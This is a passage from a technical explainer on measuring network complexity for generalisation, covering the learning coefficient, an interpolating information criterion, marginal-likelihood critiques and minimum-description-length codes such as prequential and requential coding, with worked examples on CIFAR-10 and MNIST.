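The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Setting $t = 1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the expansion that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved using algebraic geometry:

$$-\ln p(D) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

In a regular model, $\lambda = p/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the penalty in BIC. In a singular model, $\lambda$ is at most $p/2$ if some setting of the weights reproduces the true rule exactly. In the simplest singular cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in weight space that change the function.

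A model with two weights shows the difference. Let $y = abx$ plus noise, where the inputs and the noise both have variance 1, and let the prior on $a$ and $b$ be uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose the true slope is zero, so that every point with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ gives the right function.

1. The excess loss is $a^2b^2/2$, so it is below $t$ when $|ab| < s$, where $s = \sqrt{2t}$.
2. If $|a|$ is below $s$, any $b$ will do. These points make up a share $s$ of the prior.
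3. For larger $|a|$, the condition is $|b| < s/|a|$. Adding up these strips from $|a| = s$ to 1 gives $s\ln(1/s)$.
4. The total is $V(t) = \sqrt{2t}\,\big(1 + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{1}{2t}\big)$. The power of $t$ is one half and there is one logarithm, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

For 1,000 examples, BIC's penalty for the two-parameter model is $\frac22 \ln n$, or 6.9 nats, while Watanabe's is $\frac12\ln n - \ln\ln n$, or 1.5 nats. The penalty for the ordinary one-parameter model $y = cx$ is 3.5 nats, so under Watanabe's formula the model with more parameters has the smaller penalty. The margin contains 18% of the prior on $a$ and $b$, compared with 4.5% of an equally wide prior on $c$.

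The logarithm in $V(t)$ comes from the point where the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ cross. If the true slope were 0.5, the correct weights would lie on curves that never cross, and $m$ would be 1. The general calculation requires new coordinates $u_i$ in which the excess loss becomes a product of powers $u_i^{k_i}$ and the change of volume a product of powers $u_i^{h_i}$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_i+1)/k_i$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that reach it. The loss $a^2b^2$ already has this form, with both $k_i = 2$ and both $h_i = 0$, so both coordinates give 1/2. Such coordinates always exist when the loss is a smooth enough function, but finding them is usually impractical. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) describe their algorithm as the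 first to compute $\lambda$ exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters. In some of their small networks, which reuse the same weights in every layer, adding layers lowered $\lambda$.

Mattei conjectures that deeper networks generally have smaller learning coefficients than shallower ones with the same number of weights, which would help to explain why they resist overfitting. For the Inception network to beat guessing on CIFAR-10, its learning coefficient $\lambda$ would have to be below about 10,600, or 1.3% of $p/2$, even if its loss at $w^*$ were zero, and nobody knows whether $\lambda$ is that small.

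### Estimating the coefficient from data

The learning coefficient depends on the true rule, which the analyst is trying to find. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids this circularity by sampling. It draws weights with probability proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how far the draws tend to be from the best fit. The average total loss of the draws exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda T$. In a regular model, each of the $p$ directions adds $T/2$. With $T = \ln n$, the excess is $\lambda \ln n$, so the average total loss estimates the first two terms in Watanabe's expansion. Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer proposed instead averaging over the possible values of $\lambda$, which requires no sampling.

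Sampling from the whole space of weights is infeasible for a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues estimate a local coefficient around the trained weights. They draw nearby weights with a noisy version of gradient descent, subtract the loss of the trained network from the average loss of the draws and divide by $\ln n$. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that no theorem guarantees that this sampling converges, and suggest calibrating it with exact results from tiny models.

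All these methods rest on an expansion in which the network stays fixed while $n$ grows, whereas the Inception network has far more parameters than examples. This difference matters when the labels are random. With unlimited data, the best a network can then do is give every class a probability of 10%, which it can achieve by setting its last layer to zero and leaving all the earlier weights free. The loss is therefore flat in many directions, so $\lambda$ should be small. Murfet and colleagues found in small networks that simpler true rules give lower coefficients. Used as a measure of complexity, $\lambda$ would therefore wrongly rate random labels as simpler than real ones. The full expansion still separates the two cases, because with random labels the loss at $w^*$ is that of guessing. But the expansion describes a network with too much data to memorise, whereas the network in the 2016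 experiment could memorise its training set.

Ordinary training also differs from the setting of the theory, in which predictions are averaged over the posterior and the expected excess loss on fresh data is about $\lambda/n$. Gradient descent returns something closer to a single best-fitting set of weights, for which Murfet's group notes that a larger constant generally replaces $\lambda$. The group trained small networks and then averaged over the posterior for only the last layer or two, which lowered the error compared with using a single set of weights. Averaging with Laplace's method gave errors at least ten times as high as the other methods.

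### A criterion for models that interpolate

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, drop the assumption of large $n$ and start from models that fit every label exactly. They use a duality between weights and predictions. A prior on the weights implies a prior on the model's predictions for the training inputs, so the evidence is the same whether one averages over weights or over predictions. When there are more weights than labels, the average over predictions has fewer dimensions. As the assumed noise shrinks to zero, the evidence becomes the density that the prior on predictions gives to the observed labels.

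The earlier linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. If each weight has a normal prior with variance $\tau$, the prediction $w_1 + 2w_2$ has a normal distribution with variance $5\tau$. The evidence is the density of that distribution at 5, so a one-dimensional formula replaces the integral over two weights. The evidence is highest at $\tau = 5$.

For a nonlinear model, Hodgkinson's group approximates the density by concentrating the prior around $\hat w$, the most probable weights among those that interpolate. The result is

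$$\text{IIC} = \ln\ln\frac{\varphi(w_0)}{\varphi(\hat w)} + \frac1N \ln\det(JJ^\top) + \frac1N \ln K - \ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples times the number of outputs, and lower scores are better. Each term has its own role:

- **Prior.** The first term compares the density of the prior at its peak $w_0$ with its density at $\hat w$. It is large if fitting the data requires weights that were improbable beforehand.
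- **Sharpness.** $J$ contains the derivatives of all the training predictions with respect to all the weights. The determinant is large if small changes in the weights move the predictions a lot.
- **Curvature.** $K$ compares how quickly the prior falls off along the set of interpolating weights with how quickly it falls off around its peak.
- **Correction.** The last term adjusts for the number of labels.

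In linear regression with a normal prior, $J$ is the matrix of inputs $X$, $K$ equals 1, and $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm solution. Apart from a constant, the criterion becomes

$$\text{IIC} = 2\ln\|\hat w\| + \frac1n \ln\det(XX^\top) - \ln n$$

This fixes one problem with the norm, its dependence on scale. Doubling every feature lowers the first term by $2\ln 2$ and raises the second by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. The formula can also pass the random-label test. The second term depends only on the inputs, so if random labels require a weight vector ten times as long, the score rises by 4.6. With wavelets on MNIST, the norm rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved, which raises the first term by 1.1. The criterion would give the right ranking only if the second term fell by more than that, and Zhang's group did not report the numbers needed to check.

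Hodgkinson's group tested the formula on samples of 1,000 MNIST digits with random wave-like features. They used BIC below the interpolation threshold and the new criterion above it. Away from the threshold, the combined curve showed a double descent like that of the test error. A companion paper, *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023), turned the score into an upper bound on test error that holds as the noise shrinks to zero and the number of examples then grows.

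The criterion does not cover classifiers trained with log loss, such as the Inception network, because no finite weights bring that loss to zero. Hodgkinson's group suggests training with squared error on the class probabilities instead. The derivation also assumes that the rows of $J$ are independent and that the most probable interpolating weights are unique. Strictly speaking, the second assumption fails in any network with interchangeable hidden units, since swapping two of them gives another equally probable solution. The largest difficulty is the prior, which, for a network trained without an explicit penalty, has to represent whatever preference the starting weights and the training algorithm create. Nobody has written down such a prior.

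A follow-up, *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026), stays with linear models but varies the prior by considering solutions that minimise $\sum_j |w_j|^q$ instead of only the sum of squares. For $q = 2$ and $q = 3$, adding features lowers the part of the score that depends on the size of the weights and raises the sharpness part. For $q = 1$, which sets many weights to exactly zero, both parts fall. Across eight data sets, the rank correlation between the score and the test error ranged from 0.79 to 1.00.

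These correlations are less impressive than they look. Within each data set only the number of features varied, and the score generally fell as features were added. Where the score's correlation with test error is almost 1, the test error must have fallen in nearly the same order, so the number of features alone would have predicted the ranking about as well. The comparison with polynomial features is more informative, because these features predicted poorly and the score moved with the test error instead of falling steadily. For $q$ above 2, the method also stops working in large models. With $q = 3$, it works only up to three times as many features as examples.

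### Gibbs-based criteria

Besides their version of Akaike's criterion, Chen and colleagues derived a version of BIC that uses Mattei's formula directly. The score is the training loss of weights drawn from the posterior, plus $1/n$ times the KL divergence between posterior and prior. The formula is exact for any $p$ and $n$, so the score doesn't depend on Laplace's method or a large sample. When $p$ is fixed and $n$ grows, the penalty becomes BIC's $(p \ln n)/2n$ per example.

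For networks with a fixed random first layer, the group derived the divergence in closed form when $p$ and $n$ grow in proportion. It then fitted such networks to 200 examples of a noisy linear rule. The test error peaked at 200 features, then fell with more features to below its lowest value before the peak. Ordinary BIC selected a model of moderate size, and WBIC also failed to track the evidence. The new criteria correctly favoured the largest models.

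The test error showed double descent, but the estimated evidence did not reproduce the peak. Changing the width of the prior also affected the divergence and the generalisation gap differently. A wider prior lets the weights grow, yet it can reduce the divergence's penalty on their size. The evidence and the test error are different quantities, and the mismatch between them cannot be due to Laplace's method, because these estimates rest on an exact formula for the evidence.

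### High evidence and worse predictions

The exact evidence can favour the worse predictor. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and gives nine heads in ten tosses. One model fixes the chance of heads at 70%, and the other treats every value as equally likely beforehand. The evidence is 0.0121 for the first model and 0.0091 for the second, so it favours the first. But after the ten tosses, the second model's predicted chance of another head is 83%, while the first model's remains 70%. The expected log loss per future toss is 0.34 nats for the second model and 0.44 for the first.

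The reason becomes clear if we write the evidence as a product of predictions, each based on the data so far:

$$p(D) = p(y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

The flexible model's poor early predictions, made before it had learned anything, lower its marginal likelihood. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) base their critique on this in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. In their view, the marginal likelihood measures how likely the prior was to produce the training data, which is the right measure for comparing fixed scientific hypotheses. Someone choosing a trained network wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. In the coin example, the penalty for early predictions is roughly fixed, so a few dozen more tosses would reverse the models' ranking. The penalty matters much more for a model that has a lot to learn from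 few examples.

Lotfi's group found that the estimated evidence for neural architectures can be negatively correlated with how well the trained networks predict. Estimates for networks of this size generally rely on Laplace's method, so these results may reflect errors in the approximation as well as the mismatch in the coin example. The group also found cases in which choosing a prior's settings by maximising the evidence leads to underfitting or overfitting. In the extreme, a prior concentrated entirely on the observed labels would have perfect evidence without having learned anything. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the same procedure often works better than cross-validation for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian relative of kernel machines.

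Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early factors of the product and scores only the later data, given the earlier data. Suppose we learn from the first five coin tosses and score the last five. If the one tail falls in the first half, the flexible model gives the scored tosses a probability of 0.27, against 0.17 for the fixed model. If it falls in the second half, the fixed model does better, with 0.07 against 0.05. The result can depend on the order of the data, but averaging the logarithms over the two cases favours the flexible model. The group found that the conditional version agrees better with performance on new data and can be used to tune thousands of settings at once. However, it is close to ordinary validation on held-out data, and it loses some of the appeal of the original, which scores a model on all the data it was fitted to.

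### Corrupted labels and the choice of prior

The exact evidence does much better on the random-label test than BIC. For a given set of images, it assigns a probability to every possible labelling, and these probabilities add up to 1. CIFAR-10 has $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings, so their average evidence is $10^{-50{,}000}$, the same probability that uniform guessing gives each one. A random labelling has less than one chance in 20,000 of exceeding that average by more than 10 nats. This holds for every architecture and every prior that the analyst fixes without seeing the labels. Weights that memorise a typical random labelling may well exist, but they can have only a tiny share of the prior probability.

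Wilson, who also co-wrote the paper by Lotfi's group, reports that the estimated evidence fell, as expected, when he altered more of the CIFAR-10 labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a ResNet. The Gaussian process fitted the noisy labels perfectly and still predicted reasonably well. These results do not contradict the critique by Lotfi and colleagues, because the evidence can work for comparing one model on two sets of labels, as in the random-label test, and still fail for comparing different models on the same labels, as in model selection.

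Wilson also disputes a well-known textbook example by Christopher Bishop, in which the evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes the result to a poor prior that gives every coefficient the same variance. With a variance of 1 for each coefficient, the typical size of a straight line at $x = 4$ is about 4, while that of a quartic is about 264. If the observed values are around 4, as in the five-point example with the true rule $y = x$, the quartic's prior puts very little probability near them.

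The penalty almost disappears if the prior gives higher powers smaller coefficients. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 1 for the constant and the slope, then falls tenfold with each further power of $x$. The typical size of the quartic at $x = 4$ is then about 4.5, nearly the same as for the line, although the quartic still has five parameters. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2000 that, with a prior of this kind, the evidence can favour models with many terms.

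## Minimum description length: ways to encode a network

A marginal likelihood also gives a message length. In the example of six heads in ten tosses, the fair-coin model gave the sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a code based on that model needs $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits to send it. The model with an adjustable chance of heads needs 11.2 bits. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen made message length the basis of a general principle for choosing models, called minimum description length, which counts the bits for the model as well as those for the data. The principle leaves the choice of code open. For deep networks, the description can be hundreds of times longer than the data or much shorter, depending on the code.

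### Sending the CIFAR-10 labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels exactly, using as few bits as possible. They can agree on anything in advance, such as an architecture, a training method and a random seed, as long as they do it without looking at the labels.

Every probability distribution gives a code in which a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If four labels have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly these lengths. None of them is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. For other probabilities the lengths are not whole numbers, but coding the whole sequence together wastes at most one bit in total. If both sides already have a model $p$, the labels therefore cost

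$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is the total log loss in bits.

Without a model, each label takes 3.32 bits to encode, or 166 kilobits for CIFAR-10 and 199 kilobits for the 60,000 MNIST labels. A network compresses the labels only if the whole message, including everything the receiver needs to reconstruct the network, is shorter than this.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of its shortest possible description, meaning the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity. The choice of programming language changes the value by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed length can run one language's programs in another. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, note that no algorithm can compute this complexity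 exactly, because none can determine in general which programs stop. Practical codes therefore give only upper bounds on it.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) prove by counting that random labels almost never have a short description. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than one labelling in 1,000 has a description more than 11 bits shorter than the 166 kilobits needed to encode the labels without a model. As with the marginal likelihood, this limit holds for any network and training method chosen in advance, so a code that compresses the real labels will almost certainly give them a shorter description than random ones.

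Kolmogorov complexity ignores a program's running time, which matters for learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) illustrates this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can name any of them. Language models trained to predict the row after 48 steps quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54. By Kolmogorov complexity, the three tasks are about equally simple. The paper instead measures structure by epiplexity, the length of the model in the shortest description of the data possible within a limit on running time.

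### Two-part codes: sending the weights

The most direct method is to train the network, send its weights $w$, and then send the labels using the network's predictions:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

At 32 bits per weight, the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network take 52.8 megabits. That is 318 times as many bits as sending the labels with no model, so using the network makes the message longer even if it predicts every label perfectly. For the network to shorten the message, its weights would have to average less than 0.1 bits each.

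Storing the weights at full precision wastes bits, because $n$ examples determine each weight of a regular model only to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Rounding the weights to steps of that size takes about $\frac12 \log_2 n$ bits per weight, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. For the Inception network, the total is still 12.9 megabits.

Methods designed to shrink networks do not close the gap either. Blier and Ollivier list published results for CIFAR-10, including a compressed network with 93.3% test accuracy whose weights take more than 14 megabits. Another method restricts training to a few thousand random directions in weight space. The receiver can generate these directions from a shared seed, so the sender transmits only the distance moved in each one. With 2,900 directions at 32 bits each, the weights take 92.8 kilobits, but the network classifies only about 70%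 of test images correctly. The total must also include the bits needed to encode the labels.

### Variational codes: sending imprecise weights

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied a code to neural networks that makes imprecise weights cheap. The two sides agree on a prior $\alpha$ over the weights. After training, the sender has a distribution $\beta$ instead of a single set of weights, and the width of $\beta$ shows how precisely each weight matters. The length is

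$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + E_{w \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

The first term depends on a trick known as bits-back coding:

1. The sender draws weights from $\beta$. As the source of randomness, it uses the bits of some other message that it has to send anyway.
2. It transmits these weights with a code based on $\alpha$, followed by the labels.
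3. The receiver now has both images and labels, so it can repeat the training and find $\beta$. From $\beta$ and the weights, it works out which random bits the sender used, and so recovers the other message for free.

Sending the weights takes $-\log_2 \alpha(w)$ bits, and the receiver recovers $-\log_2 \beta(w)$ bits, up to a rounding term that cancels. The average difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sending a value near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes a net 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits.

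The variational length is never shorter than the negative base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and equals it only when $\beta$ is the exact posterior. Researchers usually choose a $\beta$ that gives each weight an independent Gaussian, and find the means and standard deviations by gradient descent.

### Prequential codes: never sending the weights

The prequential code is based on a 1984 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. It avoids sending the weights by letting the receiver train the network too. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no model. Both sides train the same network on that block, with the same random seed, and use its predictions to code the next block. They then train on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and there are $K$ classes, the length is

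$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{w_s}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $w_s$ are the weights after training on the first $t_s$ examples. The next table works through an invented example with 1,000 labels from ten classes.

| Labels sent | Network used | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | Trained on the first 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
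| 201–400 | Trained on the first 200 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 401–1,000 | Trained on the first 400 | 1.5 | 900 |
| **Total** | | | **1,882** |

Without a model, the labels would take 3,322 bits to send. At the end of the transmission, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without being sent any more bits.

The calculation doesn't use the number of weights. Memorising earlier blocks doesn't help, because the network always predicts labels it has not yet trained on. The marginal likelihood is also a product of successive predictions, but each of its predictions averages over the posterior instead of coming from an ordinary trained network.

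### Code lengths of trained networks

Blier and Ollivier computed both codes for several networks and kept the shortest result for each. The paper gives two sets of figures for some of the variational runs, and the table shows both.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
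| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the prequential code takes about 0.9 bits per label, roughly half as many as the variational code. The shortest variational code came from a small network with two convolutional layers, while the shortest prequential code came from one with 13. Choosing a network by its variational code length would therefore lead to one that is too small and predicts badly.

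The prequential code can use more bits than guessing for the first labels, because a large network trained on a few hundred images can be confidently wrong. The 13-layer network predicted better than guessing after about 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but needed about 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Lotfi and colleagues criticised the marginal likelihood for the same penalty on early predictions. In the prequential code, the sender can reduce this penalty by also specifying which of several models to use for each block. This adds very few bits and reduces the total to 34.6 kilobits. Using only the large network and choosing how many epochs to train it for each block works almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits.

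Classical theory does not predict such a large difference between the codes. For a regular model with many examples, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly the same length, with the same penalty as the Bayesian information criterion. Deep networks do not meet the conditions for this result. Blier and Ollivier suggest that gradient descent may find a poor $\beta$, that independent bell curves may be too crude, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long. They tried several priors and got similar results. Part of the difference may also come from training, since the best prequential network used data augmentation and batch normalisation, and the same architecture had a longer code without them.

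### Random labels and the choice of code

For the random-label test, Blier and Ollivier trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, using the variational code length as the loss. With true labels, the total code length was well below the length with no model, and describing the weights took about half of the total. With random labels, the trained network guessed uniformly, its weights carried no information, and the total length was the same as with no model.

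This network did not memorise the random labels, although the same architecture does under ordinary training. The experiment therefore shows that variational training avoids memorisation when it would not shorten the code, but it does not measure the code length of a network that has already memorised the labels. The prequential code can be used with networks that memorise. Each network in the sequence may fit all the random labels it has seen, but it cannot predict those in the next block. By the counting argument, the total code length for random CIFAR-10 labels will almost certainly be at least 166 kilobits, compared with 45.3 kilobits for the real labels.

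The 32-bit two-part code fails the same test. The weights of the Inception network take 52.8 megabits with either set of labels, and since the network fits both perfectly, the rest of the code length can differ by at most 0.3% of that. The fault lies with the code, not with the principle of minimum description length. A large network does allow a short description of the real labels, but sending its weights one by one is a very inefficient way to write that description.

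### Does a prequential code describe the model?

Every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, so the code describes the data with the help of a training algorithm, and its length is not the length of a description of the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, make the objection precise by splitting the expected length into two parts:

$$E[L_{\text{preq}}] = \text{randomness of the data} + \sum_t \text{KL}(\text{true distribution} \,\|\, \text{model at step } t)$$

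Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model starts by predicting heads with 50% probability. Encoding the first toss takes 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits come from the model's error and 0.47 from the coin's randomness. Once the model has learned the right probability, each further toss still takes 0.47 bits on average. Encoding 10,000 tosses therefore takes at least 4,690 bits on average, although the model consists of a single number.

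Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference between the code length and the final network's loss on the same data as the information that the weights contain about the labels. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the code length and the loss are both only upper limits on the length of the shortest description, so their difference need not be an upper limit on anything. Even if a program of that length exists, it might take far too long to run.

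### Prequential regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the prequential regret and prove what it does limit:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\hat w}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big)$$

where $\hat w$ are the weights after training on all $n$ examples. Imagine training on the same images with every set of labels that could plausibly have come with them. If there were only 1,000 equally likely sets, a training method with a fixed seed could produce at most 1,000 networks, and 10 bits would be enough to name one, however many weights it had. The theorem states that the expected regret is at least the expected length of such a name. It requires the final network to give the training labels a probability at least as high as someone could achieve by inferring them from the weights with full knowledge of how training works.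 Yang's group notes that this fails if the network underfits or if its weights identify the labels almost uniquely.

This answers the objection only in part. With a fixed seed and fixed images, the weights are a function of the labels, so encoding the weights can never take more bits on average than encoding the labels. For a network that interpolates, the regret is nearly the whole prequential length, so the theorem adds little to this bound. The code for the weights also depends on the true distribution of the labels, which nobody knows, so no sender could use it.

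The experimental evidence is stronger. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, and repeated each combination with different seeds and samples. They kept the runs with training accuracy above 85%. The correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92 for both log loss and error. The best competing measure, which combines estimates of the information in the weights and in the network's internal features, reached 0.84 for log loss and 0.72 for error.

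On CIFAR-100, the group trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and again found correlations of at least 0.9. Three heavily regularised networks, all with training accuracy below 25%, had negative regret, which cannot be interpreted as a description length.

The test covers one family of architectures on two related sets of photographs, without random labels. Each block serves as held-out data for the network trained on the earlier blocks, so for networks that fit their training data, the regret per example is close to an average of held-out losses at smaller training sizes. Networks that predict well after 5,000 or 10,000 images tend to predict well after 15,000, so the correlations are less surprising than they seem. The regret needs no separate test set, but it is closer to cross-validation than to a measure of simplicity.

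### Subtracting the test loss

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \times \text{test loss per example}$$

They aim to measure how much fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, adds to what the model can predict about new examples. To see how this differs from regret, suppose the final network in the example with 1,000 labels has a training loss of 0.02 bits per label and a test loss of 1.3. For random labels, assume the networks predict new labels no better or worse than guessing and the final training loss is again 0.02.

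| Quantity | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential length | 1,882 bits | 3,322 bits |
| Regret | 1,862 bits | 3,302 bits |
| Excess description length | 582 bits | 0 bits |

Regret is higher for random labels than for real ones because it measures everything the network has stored about its training labels. The order is reversed for excess description length, which measures only the stored information that helps with new examples.

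The value of zero depends on the test loss staying at the level of guessing. A network that memorises random labels is often confidently wrong on new images, which raises its test loss and can make the excess description length negative. Donoway's group proves that the expected value is not negative if no training step raises the expected test loss, but training that memorises noise can break this condition. The formula describes what a network has learned, but it cannot replace held-out data in model selection because it contains the test loss.

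### A code for the model itself

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by using requential coding, which encodes the model alone. It applies to models that generate data, such as language models. A "student" model generates many candidate training batches using a random number generator that the receiver can also run. A "teacher", usually a model trained on real data, picks one candidate according to a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the index of the chosen candidate, and both sides train the student on that batch.

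Encoding each choice takes about $\text{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$ bits, plus a small overhead. If the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 90%, this is 0.53 bits per toss. As the student approaches the teacher, the number of bits falls towards zero, whereas a prequential code would still need 0.47 bits per toss.

The resulting codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones. For language models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of a fixed computing budget, the codes take about 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. However, the code describes the student, which is only an approximate copy of the original teacher network. Sending the code can also be impractical, because the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of bits, so Qiu's group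 calculates the length without building the message.

The simpler method of subtracting the final loss may be good enough for rough comparisons. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the estimates from this method were typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two sets of estimates correlated well, especially among similar datasets.

### Singular models

A better two-part code is possible when many settings of the weights give the same function. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs one from a finite list of functions, spaced so that $n$ examples could barely tell neighbouring ones apart. Each function's code length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that exactly or approximately produces it, so functions that many settings of the weights can produce have short codes.

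In the earlier comparison of $y = abx$ with $y = cx$, 18% of the first model's weight space and 4.5% of the second's gave a slope close enough to the true value of zero. Specifying the function therefore takes about 2.5 bits in the first model and 4.5 bits in the second.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the excess length over the best possible code is, up to a constant, the penalty in Watanabe's expansion of the marginal likelihood, $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true rule. Like Watanabe's expansion, it does not cover networks with more parameters than examples.

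The group also compared estimates of the learning coefficient with how well real networks withstand compression. They took training checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training ($R^2$ = 0.98). But the estimated coefficient and the required precision both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will correlate strongly. The fits also leave out some checkpoints.

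### Which pattern a network learns

Description length also gives an account of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare the two-part lengths of competing rules as the number of examples $N$ grows:

$$\text{total length} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{bits per label with that rule}$$

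Suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label to encode, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The shape rule gives the shorter total only when there are more than $1{,}950 / 0.4 = 4{,}875$ examples.

Marty's group tested this by training networks to sort MNIST digits into small and large numbers. The digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark each gave a clue to the answer. Colour was easy to learn but less reliable. The watermarks were highly predictive, but using them meant memorising many patterns. To estimate the description length of the rule based on each clue, the group shuffled the other two clues, trained a network and subtracted the final loss from the prequential length.

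As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one setting and from shape to watermarks in the other. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the second switch, as predicted. By causing that switch, more data made the networks less reliable on images from new sources, where the link between watermark and label no longer held.

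The agreement is partly built in, because a rule that a network needs many examples to learn has a long estimated description length, and the network will also adopt that rule late. The prediction of when one clue overtakes another goes beyond this built-in agreement, but only for clues that the experimenters could separate cleanly. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, whereas real networks changed over gradually.

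### Optimal codes and the difficulty of finding them

All of these codes can miss regularities that another code would capture. Shaw and colleagues ask whether a code for Transformers could capture every regularity that a program can express. In principle, the ideal two-part code minimises

$$K(f) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_f(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function $f$ that produces the predictions. Up to a constant, no other two-part code does better on any dataset.

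They prove that codes for Transformers can approach this ideal as the networks grow. In their construction, a Transformer imitates a general-purpose computer. A fixed set of weights acts as an interpreter, and adjustable inputs placed before the real ones hold the program. The network's code length is then essentially the length of the program. They also prove the result for a variational code that can be used with gradient descent, in which groups of weights share a prior with several peaks.

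The guarantee holds only up to a constant, which can matter a lot for real datasets. The CIFAR-10 labels contain only 166 kilobits in total, so a constant of that size would make the guarantee worthless for them.

Training is a more immediate problem. Shaw's group trained Transformers to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, then tested them on longer strings. They compared random starting weights with a hand-built solution.

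| Starting weights | Training loss | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
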